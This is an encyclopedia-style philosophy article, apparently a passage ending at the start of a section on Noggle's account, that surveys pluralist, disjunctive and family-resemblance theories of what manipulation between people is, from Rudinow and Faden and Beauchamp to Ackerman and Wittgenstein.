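# Pluralist, Disjunctive and Family-Resemblance Accounts of Manipulation

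## What it would mean for manipulation to be many things

Manipulation is a way of getting other people to think, feel or act as one wants. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by offering reasons, and from coercion, which works by force or by threats too serious to resist. Writers on free will also use the word for the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brain surgery, brainwashing or supernatural means. Ordinary manipulation received little attention in its own right until recently and appeared mostly in discussions of consent, advertising and politics. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says a theory of manipulation should explain both what the word means and what moral status manipulation has. Whether manipulation is one thing or many is a dispute about meaning, but it bears on the moral question because nobody can explain why manipulation is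 wrong without some idea of what it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has tried giving her reasons and failed, and he is unwilling to use force. The entry lists ten tactics still open to him. For example, he might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty for preferring Y, or nag. He might convince her that her friends will scorn her if she does Y (peer pressure), make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship (emotional blackmail). He might also draw her attention to something about Y that she fears and heighten the fear.

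All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, though the entry notes that people may disagree about particular items. The details also matter. If Y is seriously immoral, perhaps making Tonya feel guilty about it isn't manipulative. A good theory might also lead us to revise some of our judgments.

Several of the tactics work by trickery, which leads a person into a faulty belief, emotion, desire or focus of attention. Exaggeration gives Tonya a false belief about X, gaslighting makes her wrongly distrust her own judgment, and the guilt trip makes her feel guilty without cause. Others work by pressure, which penalizes refusal but stops short of coercion. When Irving sulks, Tonya may see exactly what he is doing and believe nothing false about it, but give in because his company has become unpleasant. Nagging is similar. Charm is harder to place, since Irving can charm Tonya without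 misleading her and, if he stays charming when she says no, he doesn't penalize her refusal either.

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives an even more varied list. In one case, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. In another, an adult sulks until a friend gives in. In a third, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle wondered "what, if anything, unites these cases".

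### Many mechanisms, one effect

Manipulative tactics clearly vary, and the psychological processes by which they work, their mechanisms, may vary too. Pluralism about manipulation is the claim that manipulation covers several unrelated mechanisms and that no feature unites them. The rival view is a unified account, on which all manipulation shares one feature that other influence lacks.

The claim that no feature unites the mechanisms of manipulation needs its own argument, because many mechanisms can fall under a single concept if what matters for the concept is an effect. Poisons are an example. Cyanide prevents cells from using oxygen, carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place in the blood, botulinum toxin blocks the signals that pass from nerve to muscle, and caustic soda burns the tissue it touches. All four are called poisons because they injure a living body through their chemical action,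 which someone who compared only the mechanisms would miss.

A theory of manipulation could have the same structure. Trickery and pressure might both produce the same result, such as a decision that goes wrong in some particular way. Or the common element might be the influencer's intention or attitude towards the target. A pluralist who has shown that guilt trips and sulking engage different psychological processes must therefore still show that no effect, aim or attitude is common to all the cases. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a pathologist can detect an injury without knowing beforehand whether the substance counts as a poison, whereas it is less clear that anyone can recognize the right kind of "bad decision" without already having a view on whether manipulation produced it.

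Not just any common element is enough. All of Irving's tactics are attempts to change what Tonya does, but so is honest advice. In the literature on defining games, some have proposed, for instance, that all games are activities or that all of them have a location in space and time. Raatzsch, in *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, dismisses such proposals as empty because nobody can imagine a game without these features.

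Manipulation could also be many things in the sense that several concepts share the word. D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, puts the number of definitions in the literature at perhaps 20. The responses to his own definition led him to conclude that "manipulation" names several closely related concepts, which agree on a wide range of ordinary cases but diverge in the edge cases that interest philosophers. If so, two theorists who disagree about an edge case may both be right, each about a different concept. But each concept could still be unified, so D'Ambrosio's conclusion does not by itself support pluralism in the sense defined above.

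### The forms a definition can take

If the question is about a single concept, the conditions for applying that concept could take at least five forms. In the table, M stands for "this act is manipulation" and the other letters stand for features an act may have.

| Form | Schema | When an act counts |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | M if and only if F | It has F |
| Disjunction | M if and only if A or B | It has either feature; each is sufficient by itself |
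| Conjunction | M if and only if A and B | It has both features |
| Threshold cluster | M if and only if at least k of the criteria C1 to Cn | It meets enough criteria, whichever they are |
| Open cluster | C1 to Cn all count towards M, and no fixed rule combines them | It is sufficiently like the clear cases |

A disjunctive account of manipulation uses the "A or B" form, and trickery and pressure are the natural candidates for A and B. Cluster accounts use one of the last two forms, so no single criterion is necessary. (A threshold of n out of n would make every criterion necessary, so k has to be smaller than n.) Every form except the open cluster is a definition in the strict sense, because it states necessary and sufficient conditions. An "A or B" account is therefore a definition even if A and B have no feature in common, though readers can easily mistake it for an admission that no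 definition exists.

If A is trickery and B is pressure, there is little reason to favor the conjunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that peer pressure can work without any false belief, and that misdirection can work without any pressure. The conjunction would exclude both cases, while the disjunction includes them and almost everything else on Irving's list but doesn't explain why trickery and pressure belong under one heading.

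### Family resemblance and its critics

The classic statement of the open cluster is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 66, Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and others have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that there must be something. Many games amuse, but chess and noughts and crosses differ greatly in how much they do. Many have winners and losers, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Skill in chess is unlike skill in tennis. Some features drop out and others appear as one passes from group to group. In section 67, Wittgenstein calls this pattern "family resemblances", because members of a family resemble one another in build, eye colour, gait or temperament without any one trait common to all. He also compares it to a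 thread, whose strength comes from the overlap of many fibres and does not depend on any one fibre running the whole length. Shawver, in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, reads the new metaphor as a replacement for Plato's idea of an essence.

Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein and the unity of good*, identifies two features of family-resemblance concepts. First, similarities connect their instances, sometimes indirectly, so two instances with nothing in common can belong to the same family if intermediate instances link them. Second, their boundaries are open, because a new case can join by resembling some existing cases without sharing anything with the rest. Neither feature makes the word ambiguous. Wittgenstein contrasted "game" with "bank", which has several independent meanings.

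Critics have found this too permissive. McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, objects that everything is similar to everything else in some respect. If looking like someone who looks like Winston Churchill were enough to belong to a class, the class would include certain breeds of dog and even clouds. McGinn argues that a family resemblance, spelled out, is only an "uninteresting disjunction" of having the family's eyes, or its nose, or its gait, and so on. He also observes that golf is a game while hitting stones with sticks to clear land is not, although the two look alike. The same problem arises for manipulation. A doctor who truthfully describes what an untreated tumour will do may frighten a patient as much as Irving frightens Tonya, but this likeness does not settle whether the doctor manipulates the patient.

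One can answer McGinn by restricting which resemblances count. A cluster theorist lists the relevant criteria and ignores other similarities, so an act is not manipulation just because it resembles a guilt trip in some way. This meets the objection as stated but raises the question of why those criteria are on the list. If they were chosen on some principle, that principle looks like the common feature the theory was supposed to do without, and otherwise the list is arbitrary. A Wittgensteinian would probably say that the criteria are the ones speakers rely on when they extend the word from old cases to new ones. That is a respectable answer, but it explains how people use the word and may not explain why that usage is worth keeping.

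McGinn also holds that the search for a definition of games succeeded, because Bernard Suits defined a game as a rule-governed activity in which the player voluntarily chooses an inefficient means to the goal. Sandis (2021), in *Family Games*, calls Suits the most famous of Wittgenstein's detractors and also finds talk of "family resemblance concepts" problematic, but not for the detractors' reasons. McGinn adds that even if Suits was wrong, a concept can be indefinable without being a family-resemblance concept. Lines may be long, short, straight or squiggly, and "line" may be impossible to define in other terms, yet it seems odd to say that lines form a mere family, since the concept could be basic. Likewise, a long record of refuted definitions of manipulation does not establish a cluster account, because manipulation might be a single thing that nobody can define in other terms.

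Kuusela gives a reason to think that Wittgenstein's purpose doesn't depend on how the dispute about games is settled. On his reading, Wittgenstein was recommending a method, which required only that some concepts might lack a common defining feature. When definitions keep failing, the method is to look at how people learn the word and from what examples, and to consider whether it has a family of uses. In an earlier manuscript that Kuusela quotes, Wittgenstein even allowed that a feature might be common to the whole family without defining the concept.

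### Counting criteria

How far a cluster account differs from a disjunctive one is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take five criteria, A to E, and let an act count as manipulation if it meets at least three. There are ten ways of choosing three criteria from five: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE. An act that meets four or five criteria already contains one of these triples. "At least three of five" is therefore equivalent to a disjunction with ten alternatives, each of them a conjunction of three criteria. In general the number of alternatives is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. Ten criteria with a threshold of five would yield 252 alternatives. (Cohen, whose own account of manipulation is a cluster account, sets no threshold.)

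The equivalence holds even if the criteria have unequal weight. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 possible profiles, from meeting none to meeting all. Any fixed rule, however elaborate, divides those profiles into ones that count as manipulation and ones that do not, and a list of the ones that count is a disjunction. So a cluster account with a fixed rule is a long disjunctive definition written compactly. A cluster account differs from a disjunctive definition only if it leaves the rule unfixed or the list of criteria open.

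Wittgenstein anticipated the appeal to disjunction in the *Philosophical Investigations*. In section 67 he rejects the suggestion that the disjunction is itself the common property. He thinks this plays with words, as if the overlapping of a thread's fibres were one more fibre. In section 68 an imagined objector proposes to define "number" as the logical sum, or disjunction, of cardinal numbers, rational numbers, real numbers and so on, and to define "game" in the same way. Wittgenstein replies that one can give a word rigid limits like this, but need not.

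The threshold also determines how few criteria two instances can share. If two acts each meet k of the n criteria, they must have at least 2k minus n in common, because there are only n criteria to meet. They can share none only if the threshold, k, is no more than half of n. Two instances of the plain disjunction "A or B", where k is 1 and n is 2, can therefore share none, but any two instances of "three of five" must share at least one.

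Suppose the five criteria for manipulation are deception, concealment, pressure, playing on a weakness, and harm to the target. Even if every instance of manipulation meets some of them, it does not follow that all instances have one criterion in common.

- A seller lies about a car, conceals its defect and leaves the buyer poorer. (Deception, concealment, harm.)
- Irving sulks, plays on Tonya's dread of being alone, and gets her to turn down a job that would have suited her. (Pressure, weakness, harm.)
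- A friend secretly invents a story that flatters a smoker's vanity, and the smoker quits. (Deception, concealment, weakness.)

The seller and Irving both do harm. The seller and the friend both deceive and conceal, and Irving and the friend both play on a weakness. Nothing on the list is common to all three. The philosopher Renford Bambrough gave a tidier example of this pattern, which Raatzsch discusses. Each of five objects has four out of five features, and each lacks a different one. Any two of the objects share three features, but no feature belongs to all five.

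If the threshold is above one half, any two instances of manipulation have something in common, and it would be misleading to call them unrelated. Someone could therefore accept a cluster account and still reject pluralism. The strongest form of pluralism, on which the mechanisms are unrelated, needs either a low threshold or a short disjunction whose alternatives do not overlap.

### Two kinds of vagueness

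According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, it is widely agreed that a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. These can arise in two ways. "Bald" is vague in degree, because it is unclear how much hair must be missing. Other words depend on several features that can occur separately, and they are combinatorially vague when it is unclear which combinations suffice. Stein's *Psychiatric Disorders Are Soft Natural Kinds* illustrates both with the diagnosis of depression, where how much depression is required is a matter of degree and what sorts of symptoms are required is a matter of combination.

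Disease in general is another example. A patient may feel ill although the doctor finds nothing wrong, or feel well despite a tumour that shows on a scan. *Disease as a vague and thick cluster concept* treats illness, sickness and disease in the narrow sense as non-competing criteria, and uses combinatorial vagueness to explain why the debate over how to balance them appears hopeless. Felicia Ackerman applied the idea of combinatorial vagueness to manipulation in 1995.

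Manipulation seems to be vague in both ways. Whether a teenager's repeated requests for a new phone amount to nagging is a matter of degree. In another case, a speaker gives a sincere and true compliment to get a favour, and it works because the listener is insecure. Someone who knew everything about this case, including exactly how insecure the listener is, could still be unsure whether this combination of features amounts to manipulation.

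The distinction matters because borderline cases are often cited as evidence against definitions in general, and vagueness of degree is not such evidence. Even a theory that defines manipulation as pressure alone would leave it unclear how much pressure is enough. Combinatorial vagueness does count against a one-feature theory, because it can arise only when a word has several criteria. It counts equally against a cluster with a fixed threshold, because a rule such as "three of five" settles every combination in advance. If speakers are unsure about the combinations themselves, rather than ignorant of some feature that would settle the case, the open cluster describes their use of the word better than its rivals do.

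### What a theory has to do

A theory of manipulation should sort cases correctly. It should include the clear cases on Irving's list, exclude plain advice, and give a reason where it contradicts common judgment. This test is weak by itself and favours long lists of alternative conditions. For any finite set of cases, a disjunction that mentions enough features to tell them apart can match whatever verdicts people give, and adding another "or" can accommodate each new counterexample.

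A theory should also explain why the cases belong together. Unified accounts have an advantage here, so the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation advises accepting two irreducibly different forms only reluctantly, after a good-faith search for a common feature. Wittgenstein, as Kuusela reads him, is more inclined to recommend a different approach once the search has gone badly. Neither rule specifies how many definitions must fail first. A pluralist who gives up on a common feature should still explain why speakers use one word, whether by appeal to overlapping criteria, likeness to a few central cases, or a practical interest that all the cases affect.

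Finally, a theory should guide judgment on new cases. Bambrough imagined giving the name "alpha" to the star Sirius, his fountain pen, the Parthenon, the colour red, the number five and the letter Z. Someone could memorize this list but could not work out from it what he would call "alpha" next. A list of manipulative tactics could likewise be accurate about every item on it but give no guidance about new ones. For example, Irving's ten tactics do not include what people now call "sludge", the practice of making something, such as cancelling a subscription, needlessly hard in order to discourage people from doing it. A strict list would exclude sludge for that reason alone, but someone who knows why nagging is on the list can ask whether the obstacles wear a customer down in the same way.

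## The first definitions by list, 1978 to 1995

Philosophers began to write papers on the meaning of "manipulation" only in the 1970s. Joel Rudinow published one of them, which Cohen calls seminal, in the journal *Ethics* in 1978. He reported that everyone he spoke to knew at once what he meant by manipulation between people and had examples "ready at hand".

In one of Rudinow's own examples, a man called Smith asks the admitting officer of a psychiatric clinic for a bed. Smith has just had a terrible fight with his wife, and he claims that without a bed he will end up drunk, brawling, and finally in an emergency ward or jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with policemen, who have talked him down and suggest a night of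 observation. The officer admits him. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the policemen and the officer.

As Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics*, Smith does very different things to the policemen and the officer. The policemen come to believe that he is a suicide risk. The officer has heard the whole plan from Smith in advance and believes nothing false, but Smith has arranged the situation so that the officer has no viable alternative. A definition that covers both cases must include at least two ways of manipulating someone, and Rudinow's first proposal included three.

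### Rudinow's definition

Rudinow's first thesis was that one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he tries to influence the other's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by "playing on a supposed weakness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow then removed pressure from the list, holding that it is manipulative only when the person applying it aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Such pressure is already covered by playing on a weakness, so it does not need to be listed separately.

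Other pressure does not belong on the list. A robber with a gun puts his victim under extreme pressure, but the threat would move almost anyone, so the robber does not need to know his victim's weak points. Rudinow observed that most people distinguish manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, and a definition that listed "pressure" without qualification would have included coercion.

Rudinow also restricted the part about deception. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, retells Rudinow's example of a man at a fork in the road who sends travellers to Minsk when they ask him the way to Pinsk. The man deceives them, but Rudinow did not count this as manipulation, because the man takes advantage of their existing goal of reaching Pinsk and leaves it unchanged. To manipulate them, he would have to change their goals or give them new ones. Rudinow's final definition therefore requires "complex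 motivation", brought about either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness.

The definition requires complex motivation together with either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. All manipulation therefore involves complex motivation, but this does not unify the account, because other kinds of influence can involve it too. A friend who honestly persuades someone to take up the violin, for example, also gives her a new goal. Requiring complex motivation rules out some cases but does not explain why deception and playing on a weakness belong together.

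It is also hard to say when a goal has changed. Todd imagines that the man at the fork tells the travellers that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so they had better go to Minsk. They adopt a new goal because of a lie, yet Todd expects that they would later feel duped rather than manipulated. Rudinow could reply that their deeper plans are the same and that going to Minsk is only a second-best way of pursuing them. But most new desires serve some older one, so this reply would exclude many of the cases he wanted to include. Todd suspects that the lie is not sophisticated enough, since it relies on people's general readiness to believe strangers and not on special knowledge of these travellers.

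Together, the two alternatives cover many tactics. Deception includes exaggeration, misdirection and the policemen at the water tower. Playing on a supposed weakness includes flattery, temptation, and sulking at someone who can't bear to be out of favour. The word "supposed" matters because Rudinow was defining attempted manipulation. Someone who flatters a colleague because he wrongly believes she is vain is still attempting to manipulate her.

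The "or" is necessary because "weakness" is not common to every case. A liar may play on his victim's gullibility, but people who fall for lies need not be gullible. A careful buyer who checks a car's papers may still be fooled by a skilled forger. If her readiness to believe a plausible document is a weakness, so is every trait through which one person can influence another, including the readiness to accept a good argument.

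On a narrower reading, where weaknesses are defects such as vanity or timidity, Rudinow's own case is doubtful. The admitting officer gives in because a conscientious official cannot turn away a man whom the police think suicidal, and conscientiousness is a weakness only in the sense that Smith can use it. This reading does separate manipulation from other influence, but deception then needs its own entry in the definition. If "weakness" means anything a manipulator can use, it covers both deception and the officer's case but no longer separates manipulation from other influence.

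*Manipulative Actions* avoids the problem by leaving such cases out. In a footnote, Noggle describes Rudinow's subject as "maneuvering" a person from outside, which he compares to herding cattle. He compares manipulation in his own sense to riding a horse. This distinction makes a common feature easier to find, but it excludes a case that Rudinow considered beyond question.

### Options, information and the mind

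Medical ethicists came to the same problem through the question of consent. A patient's consent is worth little if somebody has wrongly interfered with it, and such interference need not involve force or threats. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, written with Nancy King, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) used manipulation as a "catch all category". On their definition, a person manipulates another by intentionally and successfully influencing him, either by altering his actual choices without coercion or by altering his perception of those choices without persuasion. Unlike Rudinow, they defined successful manipulation rather than the attempt.

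They distinguished three kinds of manipulation. One, manipulation of options, changes what a person can choose or the consequences of a choice. For example, a hospital might offer a patient an earlier appointment if she joins a drug trial. The offer changes her options without giving her false beliefs or impairing her reasoning.

Manipulation of information changes a person's understanding of the situation by means other than persuasion. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might mention the 90% survival rate and not the 10% fatality rate, because patients seem to agree more readily when they hear the survival rate.

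Psychological manipulation works on mental processes other than understanding. For example, in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013), Dr. Khan is short of volunteers for a trial. A colleague advises him to make patients wait and then receive them from behind his desk, wearing a white coat and stethoscope, because patients "don't like to say no to doctors".

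The kinds of manipulation can overlap. Faden and Beauchamp describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but he is intimidated and agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. The doctor has attached a penalty to refusal, which looks like manipulation of options, but he has also played on the patient's awe of his role. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this case when it places the book among theories of manipulation as pressure. Faden and Beauchamp's general definition is wider than that, since it also covers a doctor who lies about side effects without exerting any pressure.

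Manipulation is such a wide category because it is defined as a remainder. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) describes the predominant scheme in bioethics as dividing influence into rational persuasion, coercion, and manipulation, which covers everything in between. A remainder can be a useful category without having a single theory to explain its members. Zoologists group insects, squid and jellyfish as invertebrates, though these animals mainly share the lack of a backbone, and nobody would expect one theory of how they all move. There is no more reason to expect a single account of how a remainder of influences works or why it is wrong.

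Mandava and Millum object that Faden and Beauchamp's definition is too broad because it includes ordinary offers. If Mudit pays Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, Mudit has altered Frank's choices without coercing him, but few people would call this manipulation. They also complain that Faden and Beauchamp, who think only some manipulation is controlling enough to invalidate consent, provide no test for identifying it.

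### Later disjunctive definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Tomlinson (1986), Sher (2011) and Mandava and Millum as following Rudinow's disjunctive approach. Mandava and Millum say that they build on his two means of manipulation, but they give three alternatives and, unlike him, explicitly state what unites them.

They call the first alternative deceptive manipulation. For example, Bill tells Anne that his bike is in perfect shape, and she buys it and finds that the brakes don't work. In motivational manipulation, one person gets another to act on desires that the other would, on reflection, reject as reasons for the act. For example, a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. The passer-by donates because she feels bad about walking on, although she has no interest in supporting the society.

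In circumstantial manipulation, someone illegitimately changes another person's options. Suppose Peter invites John to an upscale restaurant, intending to "forget" his wallet. By the time the bill arrives, John may understand his situation perfectly, and paying may be his most reasonable option. Peter's deception led John into the situation but did not concern the decision he now faces.

All three disrespect the target's autonomy without coercion, a feature Mandava and Millum built into their definition. They doubt that the everyday word refers to a single concept, and they wanted a term for the ethics of recruiting research participants, so they stipulated one. Their definition gives the stipulated term a unified meaning but leaves open whether the ordinary word has one.

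Even within Mandava and Millum's account, the three forms of manipulation wrong people in different ways. Deceptive manipulation invalidates a person's consent because she does not know what she is agreeing to. The other two forms also wrong her, but they do not invalidate her consent. If recruiters for a vaccine trial hold a group session and let the most enthusiastic women speak first so that others will follow, then on this view they manipulate the others, whose consent may still be valid.

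Circumstantial manipulation depends on a prior judgment about which means are legitimate. Someone who wants a donation from Sebastian can legitimately ask him in front of his colleagues when he happens to be in the break room, even though he would prefer not to be put on the spot. Luring him there with a false promise of free cake and then asking is manipulative only because of the lie, since the social pressure is the same in both cases.

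The three alternatives also do not simply add one to Rudinow's two. Mandava and Millum define coercion as proposing to make someone worse off if he does not comply. Irving's warning that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship if Tonya does Y seems to meet this definition, which would make it weak coercion rather than manipulation. They note that the answer can depend on the baseline for "worse off". If the baseline is what Tonya has a right to, and Irving owes her no friendship, he has not threatened her. Either way, a standard example of manipulative pressure does not clearly fit any of their alternatives. Two theorists can thus agree that manipulation is a disjunction but disagree about what the alternatives are.

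### Six tactics among dating couples

Psychologists were also making lists in this period. Buss, Gomes and colleagues (1987), in *Tactics of Manipulation*, asked 67 undergraduates what they did to get a romantic partner to do something or stop doing something. Three judges sorted the answers and agreed on five categories (reason, regression, coercion, charm and debasement). They picked seven typical acts for each, which made a questionnaire of 35 acts.

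The main study had 118 undergraduates in 59 couples that had been dating for at least six months. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to perform each act to get their partner to start doing something, and to get their partner to stop. They also rated how likely their partner was to do the same to them, which gave four sets of ratings. Buss and colleagues analyzed each set with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items whose scores rise and fall together.

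Six groups appeared in all four analyses.

| Tactic | Typical acts |
|---|---|
| Charm | Complimenting the partner, being loving and romantic when asking |
| Silent treatment | Ignoring the partner until he or she complies |
| Coercion | Demanding, yelling, cursing, threatening |
| Reason | Giving reasons, explaining why one wants something |
| Regression | Pouting, sulking |
| Debasement | Lowering oneself, acting humble |

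The list includes both reason and coercion, although philosophers usually define manipulation by contrast with them. Reason was the tactic people reported most, with averages between 5.05 and 5.38 on the seven-point scale. Charm came next at 2.81, and debasement came last. Both reason and coercion fit the psychologists' definition of manipulation, which covered influence in general. They defined it as the tactics by which people intentionally influence, change or exploit their environment, and added that the word need not imply malevolent intent.

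Their six groups therefore cannot show that manipulation in the philosophers' sense has six kinds. Dropping reason and coercion would not help much, because factor analysis groups tactics by who uses them, not by how they work. People who wear seat belts may also be more likely to get vaccinated, though the two protect the body in unrelated ways. Likewise, yelling and threatening can belong to one factor because the same people do both. A single factor would not have shown that manipulation is unified either.

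There are also reasons to be cautious about the number six. Five of the groups match the categories from which the judges had drawn the acts, and only the silent treatment was new. A seventh factor, "reciprocity" (giving a small gift or giving something up in return), appeared in only one of the four analyses, and Buss and colleagues dropped it. When they rescaled the scores to compare each person's use of a tactic with their use of the others, no clear factors emerged.

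Buss's follow-up study, *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), covered friends and parents as well as mates and found twelve tactics. Six were the old ones, and the new ones included reciprocity and "hardball", which combined threats, lies and violence. These correspond roughly to what philosophers separate as coercion, deception and force, so a classification by who uses which tactics can group together tactics that a classification by mechanism would separate.

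### What the "or" leaves unexplained

The main objection to disjunctive accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia raises, is that a definition such as "trickery or pressure" might fit every case without explaining why one word covers both.

A disjunctivist can reply that trickery and pressure may be different phenomena, and that one word often covers different things. "Jade" covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which differ in chemical composition and crystal structure. People carved and traded both as one stone long before a chemist told them apart in the nineteenth century. The word is still useful, and "jade is either nephrite or jadeite" correctly describes what it applies to.

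If manipulation is like jade, an explanation of why trickery is wrong need not apply to pressure, just as an explanation of how nephrite forms does not apply to jadeite. One would then expect a view like Mandava and Millum's, that deceptive manipulation spoils consent and the other forms do not.

However, jade is not a complete answer. The two minerals share a name because they look and feel alike and craftsmen could use them for the same purposes. Guilt trips and forged documents do not look alike, so the disjunctivist still needs another explanation of why both are called manipulation.

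The word "manipulation" may cover many kinds of influence because of how people use it. People who have been moved by something other than good reasons often want to complain about it, even when nobody has forced or threatened them. They can call it manipulation without first working out exactly what the other person did. The history of the word fits this suggestion. Cohen traces it to the Latin for "hand" and dates the first recorded English use for controlling other people's minds to 1828. A word for skilful handling could easily spread to many ways of handling people.

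Critics may object that this tacitly relies on a common feature, since speakers who make the same complaint about trickery and pressure presumably see something objectionable in both. But the same complaint can have different grounds. In football, tripping an opponent and handling the ball are both called fouls because the rules attach similar consequences to them, and the two acts need not resemble each other. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because football has a rulebook that lists the fouls. Nobody wrote such a list for manipulation, yet speakers apply the word to new cases with some confidence. Anyone who appeals to use has to explain that confidence, and knowing that people complain about manipulation is not enough to predict which new tactics they will complain about.

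A more direct answer is to find the missing feature. Noggle claims to have done this, arguing that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake.

### Why stop at two?

If manipulation can have two unrelated forms, it could have more, and subliminal advertising is a candidate for a third. It probably does not work as people imagine, but suppose a hidden message could make viewers buy a drink without thinking. Most people would call this manipulation, yet the message need not give viewers a false belief, and it attaches no penalty to refusing. A desire for a drink on a hot day may have nothing wrong with it except its origin, so the message may not count as trickery that works through a faulty desire either.

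Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the person's circumstances. Some political tactics may be manipulation of the second kind. Opponents of a bill sometimes attach a "wrecking amendment" that makes the bill so unattractive that its own supporters vote it down. This could count as a kind of pressure, because supporters must accept the unwanted amendment to pass the bill. Gerrymandering is harder to classify as either trickery or pressure, because a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour can win without changing anyone's vote. Perhaps the party manipulates the districts rather than the voters, as a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. Noggle leaves open whether psychological and situational manipulation are one phenomenon, two closely related ones, or unrelated phenomena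 that share a name.

Rudinow went from three items to two, but only by using "weakness" broadly enough to cover pressure. A theorist can shorten a list by making its terms vaguer or lengthen it by making them more precise, so the number of items means little without a rule for counting them. Faden and Beauchamp's three kinds are nearly exhaustive by design, since any influence on a choice must work on the options, on the person's understanding of them, or on something else in the person's mind. But honest advice also works on understanding, so the definition needs the words "without coercion" and "without persuasion" to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

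Mandava and Millum have a clearer rule. Their list is complete when it covers every way of motivating people that disrespects autonomy without coercion. The rule works because they chose a feature first and then looked for its forms. Someone who denies that such a feature exists cannot use this kind of rule, but can add items as new cases turn up or say that the number of items depends on the list's purpose. A hospital checking which consents are valid may need only two headings, deceptive and other, whereas a psychologist who studies couples may need twelve.

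### Ackerman's features

In *The Concept of Manipulativeness* (1995), Felicia Ackerman connected manipulativeness with features including inhibition of rational deliberation, unethicalness, deceptiveness, playing on non-rational impulses, shrewdness and pressure. She held that no condition on her list is sufficient and that no single one "is even necessary". The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies her view as non-definitional, meaning that not even a disjunctive set of conditions captures the concept.

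Testing her claim requires two cases for each feature, one where the feature is present without manipulation and one where manipulation occurs without the feature. The table gives a possible pair for each.

| Feature | Present without manipulation | Absent from manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibits rational deliberation | A fire alarm sends people outside before they can think | The admitting officer weighs the situation correctly and admits Smith |
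| Unethical | An armed robber takes a wallet | A poker player bluffs an opponent into folding |
| Deceptive | The man at the fork sends travellers to Minsk | An adult sulks until a friend gives in |
| Plays on non-rational impulses | A man wears cologne on a date | A seller lies to a buyer who reasons carefully from what he hears |
| Shrewd | A barrister finds the one sound argument that will convince a judge | A small child nags for an ice cream |
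| Exerts pressure | A library charges fines for late books | Iago convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful |

The cases are open to dispute. *Manipulative Actions* counts lying as manipulation without Rudinow's restriction, which implies that the man at the fork does manipulate the travellers. And if Smith only "maneuvers" the officer, that case no longer shows that manipulation can leave deliberation intact. Anyone who holds that manipulation must disrupt deliberation would still have to explain the friend who sees through the sulking, weighs the unpleasantness and gives in. Whether a feature is necessary depends on which cases one accepts as manipulation, and a theorist who accepts every case that anyone has called manipulation will find very few necessary features.

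Ackerman's topic may also explain why shrewdness is on her list and on hardly any other. She was writing about manipulativeness, and shrewdness seems more closely tied to being a manipulative person than to manipulation as such. Todd argues that one can manipulate people without being manipulative. In his example, a team of neuroscientists controls a man's desires through a chip in his brain. They manipulate him as an engineer manipulates a machine, but it would be odd to call them manipulative, since they have no personal relationship with him.

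Because Ackerman's list includes unethicalness, an act can count as manipulative partly because it is wrong. Its being manipulative then cannot fully explain why it is wrong. Ackerman can accept this, because she does not make wrongness necessary for manipulation, and in some cases other features could explain why the act is wrong. But her list mixes descriptions of how an influence works with a moral judgment of it, so two people who agree on every fact about a guilt trip might still disagree about whether it is manipulative because they disagree about whether it is wrong.

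Even if Ackerman is right that no single feature is necessary or sufficient, a strict definition remains possible, because a fixed rule such as "three of five" is consistent with that claim. To rule out such a definition, she needs her further claim of combinatorial vagueness. The evidence for it has to come from mixed cases, such as the sincere compliment to an insecure listener, not from the clear cases in the table.

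Her argument also covers only the features she considered. Even if she is right about them, some other feature could be present in every case of manipulation, and Noggle proposed one in 1996, the year after her paper appeared.

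## The search for a common feature, 1996 to 2026

Noggle proposed that manipulators lead people astray. In *Manipulative Actions* he compares a mind to a machine with three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from those settings. A swindler who poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings works on her beliefs. Satan works on Christ's desires, and Iago works on Othello's jealousy. Their methods differ, but all three aim at the same kind of result, so the proposal has the same structure as the definition of "poison". Other philosophers have since proposed other common features, but each of their theories handles some cases badly.

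### Levers and ideals

Noggle gives each lever its own standard. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. The relevance requirement covers red herrings, which can mislead people even when true. A desire should match the person's own beliefs about what there is most reason to do. Temptation and conditioning both violate this standard. Skinner's students, for example, supposedly conditioned him to want to move towards the door without giving him any reason to go there. An emotion should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance.

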